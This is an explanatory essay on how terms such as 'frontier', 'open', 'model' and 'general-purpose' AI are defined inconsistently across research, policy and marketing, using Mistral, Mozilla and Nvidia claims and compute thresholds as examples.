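People also use the word "model" inconsistently. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 official, technical and policy documents, and found no clear boundary between a model and a system. They suggest defining a model as the trained parameters plus the architecture, and a system as the model plus everything else it needs, such as an interface. Many people don't make this distinction. Rijo, for example, describes a frontier model as a "general-purpose AI system".

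The distinction between a model and the service built on it can matter in practice. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over how OpenAI had collected and handled personal data to train GPT-3.5. It let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the personal data may already have become part of the model, which the changes to the service did not address.

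People also define the terms for different purposes. Sun and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Maas that distinguishes technological, sociotechnical and regulatory purposes. One could add commercial purposes. For example, California wanted a threshold that developers could check their models against, while the Frontier Model Forum wanted to recruit members.

Mistral used "frontier" inconsistently when promoting Mistral Large 4. One section of its announcement is headed "Frontier performance", but a few lines later Mistral says the model is "surpassing even frontier" competitors in some areas, which suggests that it isn't normally a frontier model.

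Claiming openness can also help to sell a model, as critics of "openwashing" complain. Microsoft, which offers Mistral Large 3 on its cloud service, calls it "fully open" and promises "reproducible results". Mistral released the weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but its announcement mentions neither training data nor training code, both of which outsiders would need to reproduce the training. Microsoft may mean only that customers can keep running the same version, which is true and useful but much less than "fully open" implies.

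### Does France have a frontier developer?

Two statements can seem to contradict each other only because they use "frontier" differently. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) classes France among the jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. About two months after the paper's cut-off date of 30 July 2026, the French company Mistral was advertising "frontier performance".

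Schwab and colleagues use California's threshold and call a company a frontier developer if published estimates by outsiders indicate that it has trained a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere fall below that threshold. Mistral's claim can still be true because it is about test results, mainly in comparison with other open models.

Mistral's new model would probably not change the classification. Mistral Large 4 uses 49 billion parameters for each token. By the usual formula, reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in pretraining would take

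10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 4.9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁴ tokens,

or 340 trillion. With 36 trillion tokens, the amount behind one of the models that the European Commission examined, the total would be about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Post-training would add to this, but it would have to take more than eight times as much computing as pretraining to reach California's line.

Misreading either statement could lead to a bad decision. Schwab and colleagues write that a place without a frontier developer "cannot regulate at the point of model creation". That is true of France for the largest American models, but French and European authorities can regulate how Mistral trains its models, however much compute it uses. A French official would be wrong to take "no frontier developer" to mean that France has no developer to regulate, and an investor would be wrong to take "frontier performance" to mean that Mistral had caught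 up with Anthropic.

Labelling whole countries complicates matters further. Britain is also on the list, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Schwab and colleagues presumably count DeepMind as part of an American company. That is defensible, but a reader could easily assume that no frontier research happens in Britain.

### Would other words work better?

People who commented on a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mainly expressed confusion about closely related terms, including "frontier AI" and "foundation models", but some appreciated having several precise terms.

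Gupta and colleagues suggest that "general-purpose" may be a better term for regulation, because it describes what a model is useful for. It would avoid arguments about which models are in the lead. However, the term would not distinguish GPT-6.2 Astra from a small, mediocre chatbot, so lawmakers would still need another term for the most capable models, as the EU did. Scientists would also lose a convenient name for models that cover many tasks within one field, such as brain imaging.

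The term "general-purpose" isn't much clearer either. Schwab and colleagues examined 101 laws, guidelines and other official documents, and only 42 of them defined general-purpose AI or something similar. "General-purpose" is supposed to mean able to do a variety of tasks, but just over two-thirds of the 52 definitions they found don't mention this ability. That share is high partly because they included definitions of generative AI, which often just list the kinds of content it produces. Even so, changing the word would leave much of the disagreement in place. The glossary in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines both "foundation model" and "frontier AI" in terms of general-purpose AI, so any doubt about what counts as general-purpose also applies to both of those terms.

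Writers could instead name an amount of compute. "A model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP" means the same thing in every country and every year, but readers learn little from it about what the model can do. Gupta and colleagues compare two models on a test of picking out objects in pictures. UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7, while Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. A specialised model would be expected to beat a general one at its own speciality, but a rule based on size would miss a small specialised model with a dangerous ability.

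A definition based on capability, such as a minimum score on a programming test, is closer to what most readers want to know. But each test covers only some skills, and developers can train their models to do well on it.

Writers can be clearer by stating the date, rank and access separately. They could write that Kimi K3.1 Pro was near the top of Artificial Analysis' index at its debut on 23 October 2026, and that the public has been able to download its weights since 4 November. Readers can check each part, and the sentence stays true after better models come out. But it's too long for a headline, and it depends on a ranking that leaves out unreleased models. It also omits whether people can adapt the model to many tasks.

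The extra words are usually worthwhile in journalism and research, but they would not work well in a law, which needs a test that developers can apply before training. "General-purpose" seems most useful as a name for the whole class. Schwab and colleagues use it this way and reserve "frontier AI" for the models at or near the state of the art.

### How to read a claim

Four questions will usually make clear what a claim about a "frontier" or "open" model means:

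- Is the label about what people can build on the model, how it ranks, or who can download it?
- What date does the claim apply to?
- Which threshold or ranking did the writer use?
- Whose definition is it, and what did they need it for?

In September 2026, Mozilla wrote, "The frontier's top four are closed. The next four are open." The ranking comes from version 4.1.1 of Artificial Analysis' index, as of 1 September. Mozilla's use of "the frontier" covers at least the top eight models, which is broader than some definitions allow. It uses "open" to mean downloadable weights unless it states otherwise, so the four open models aren't necessarily open source. The accompanying chart uses a separate colour for weights that a developer has promised but not released, which is worth checking before relying on any one model. Mozilla has an interest in the result, but it didn't produce the ranking.

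As of 17 November, the top four models were still closed, but Claude Fable 5.2, in first place, came out after Mozilla wrote the sentence, so it is best to include the date when quoting Mozilla.

Nvidia says in its frontier AI risk assessment that "frontier AI models are not currently under development at NVIDIA". This seems to contradict the glossary, in which Nvidia says it is releasing frontier models for self-driving cars. But the assessment defines a frontier model as a "highly capable general-purpose AI model", and a driving model doesn't fit that description. The assessment is also meant to explain how Nvidia manages its risks, while the glossary promotes its products. The claim may no longer hold, since "currently" refers to when Nvidia wrote the assessment.

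Nemotron is harder to classify than the driving models because people use it for reasoning, programming and mathematics, so it could well count as general-purpose. If it does, the truth of the sentence depends on whether Nemotron was "highly capable" at the time, which was Nvidia's own judgement. To check that, a reader would need an independent ranking of Nemotron from around the same date.
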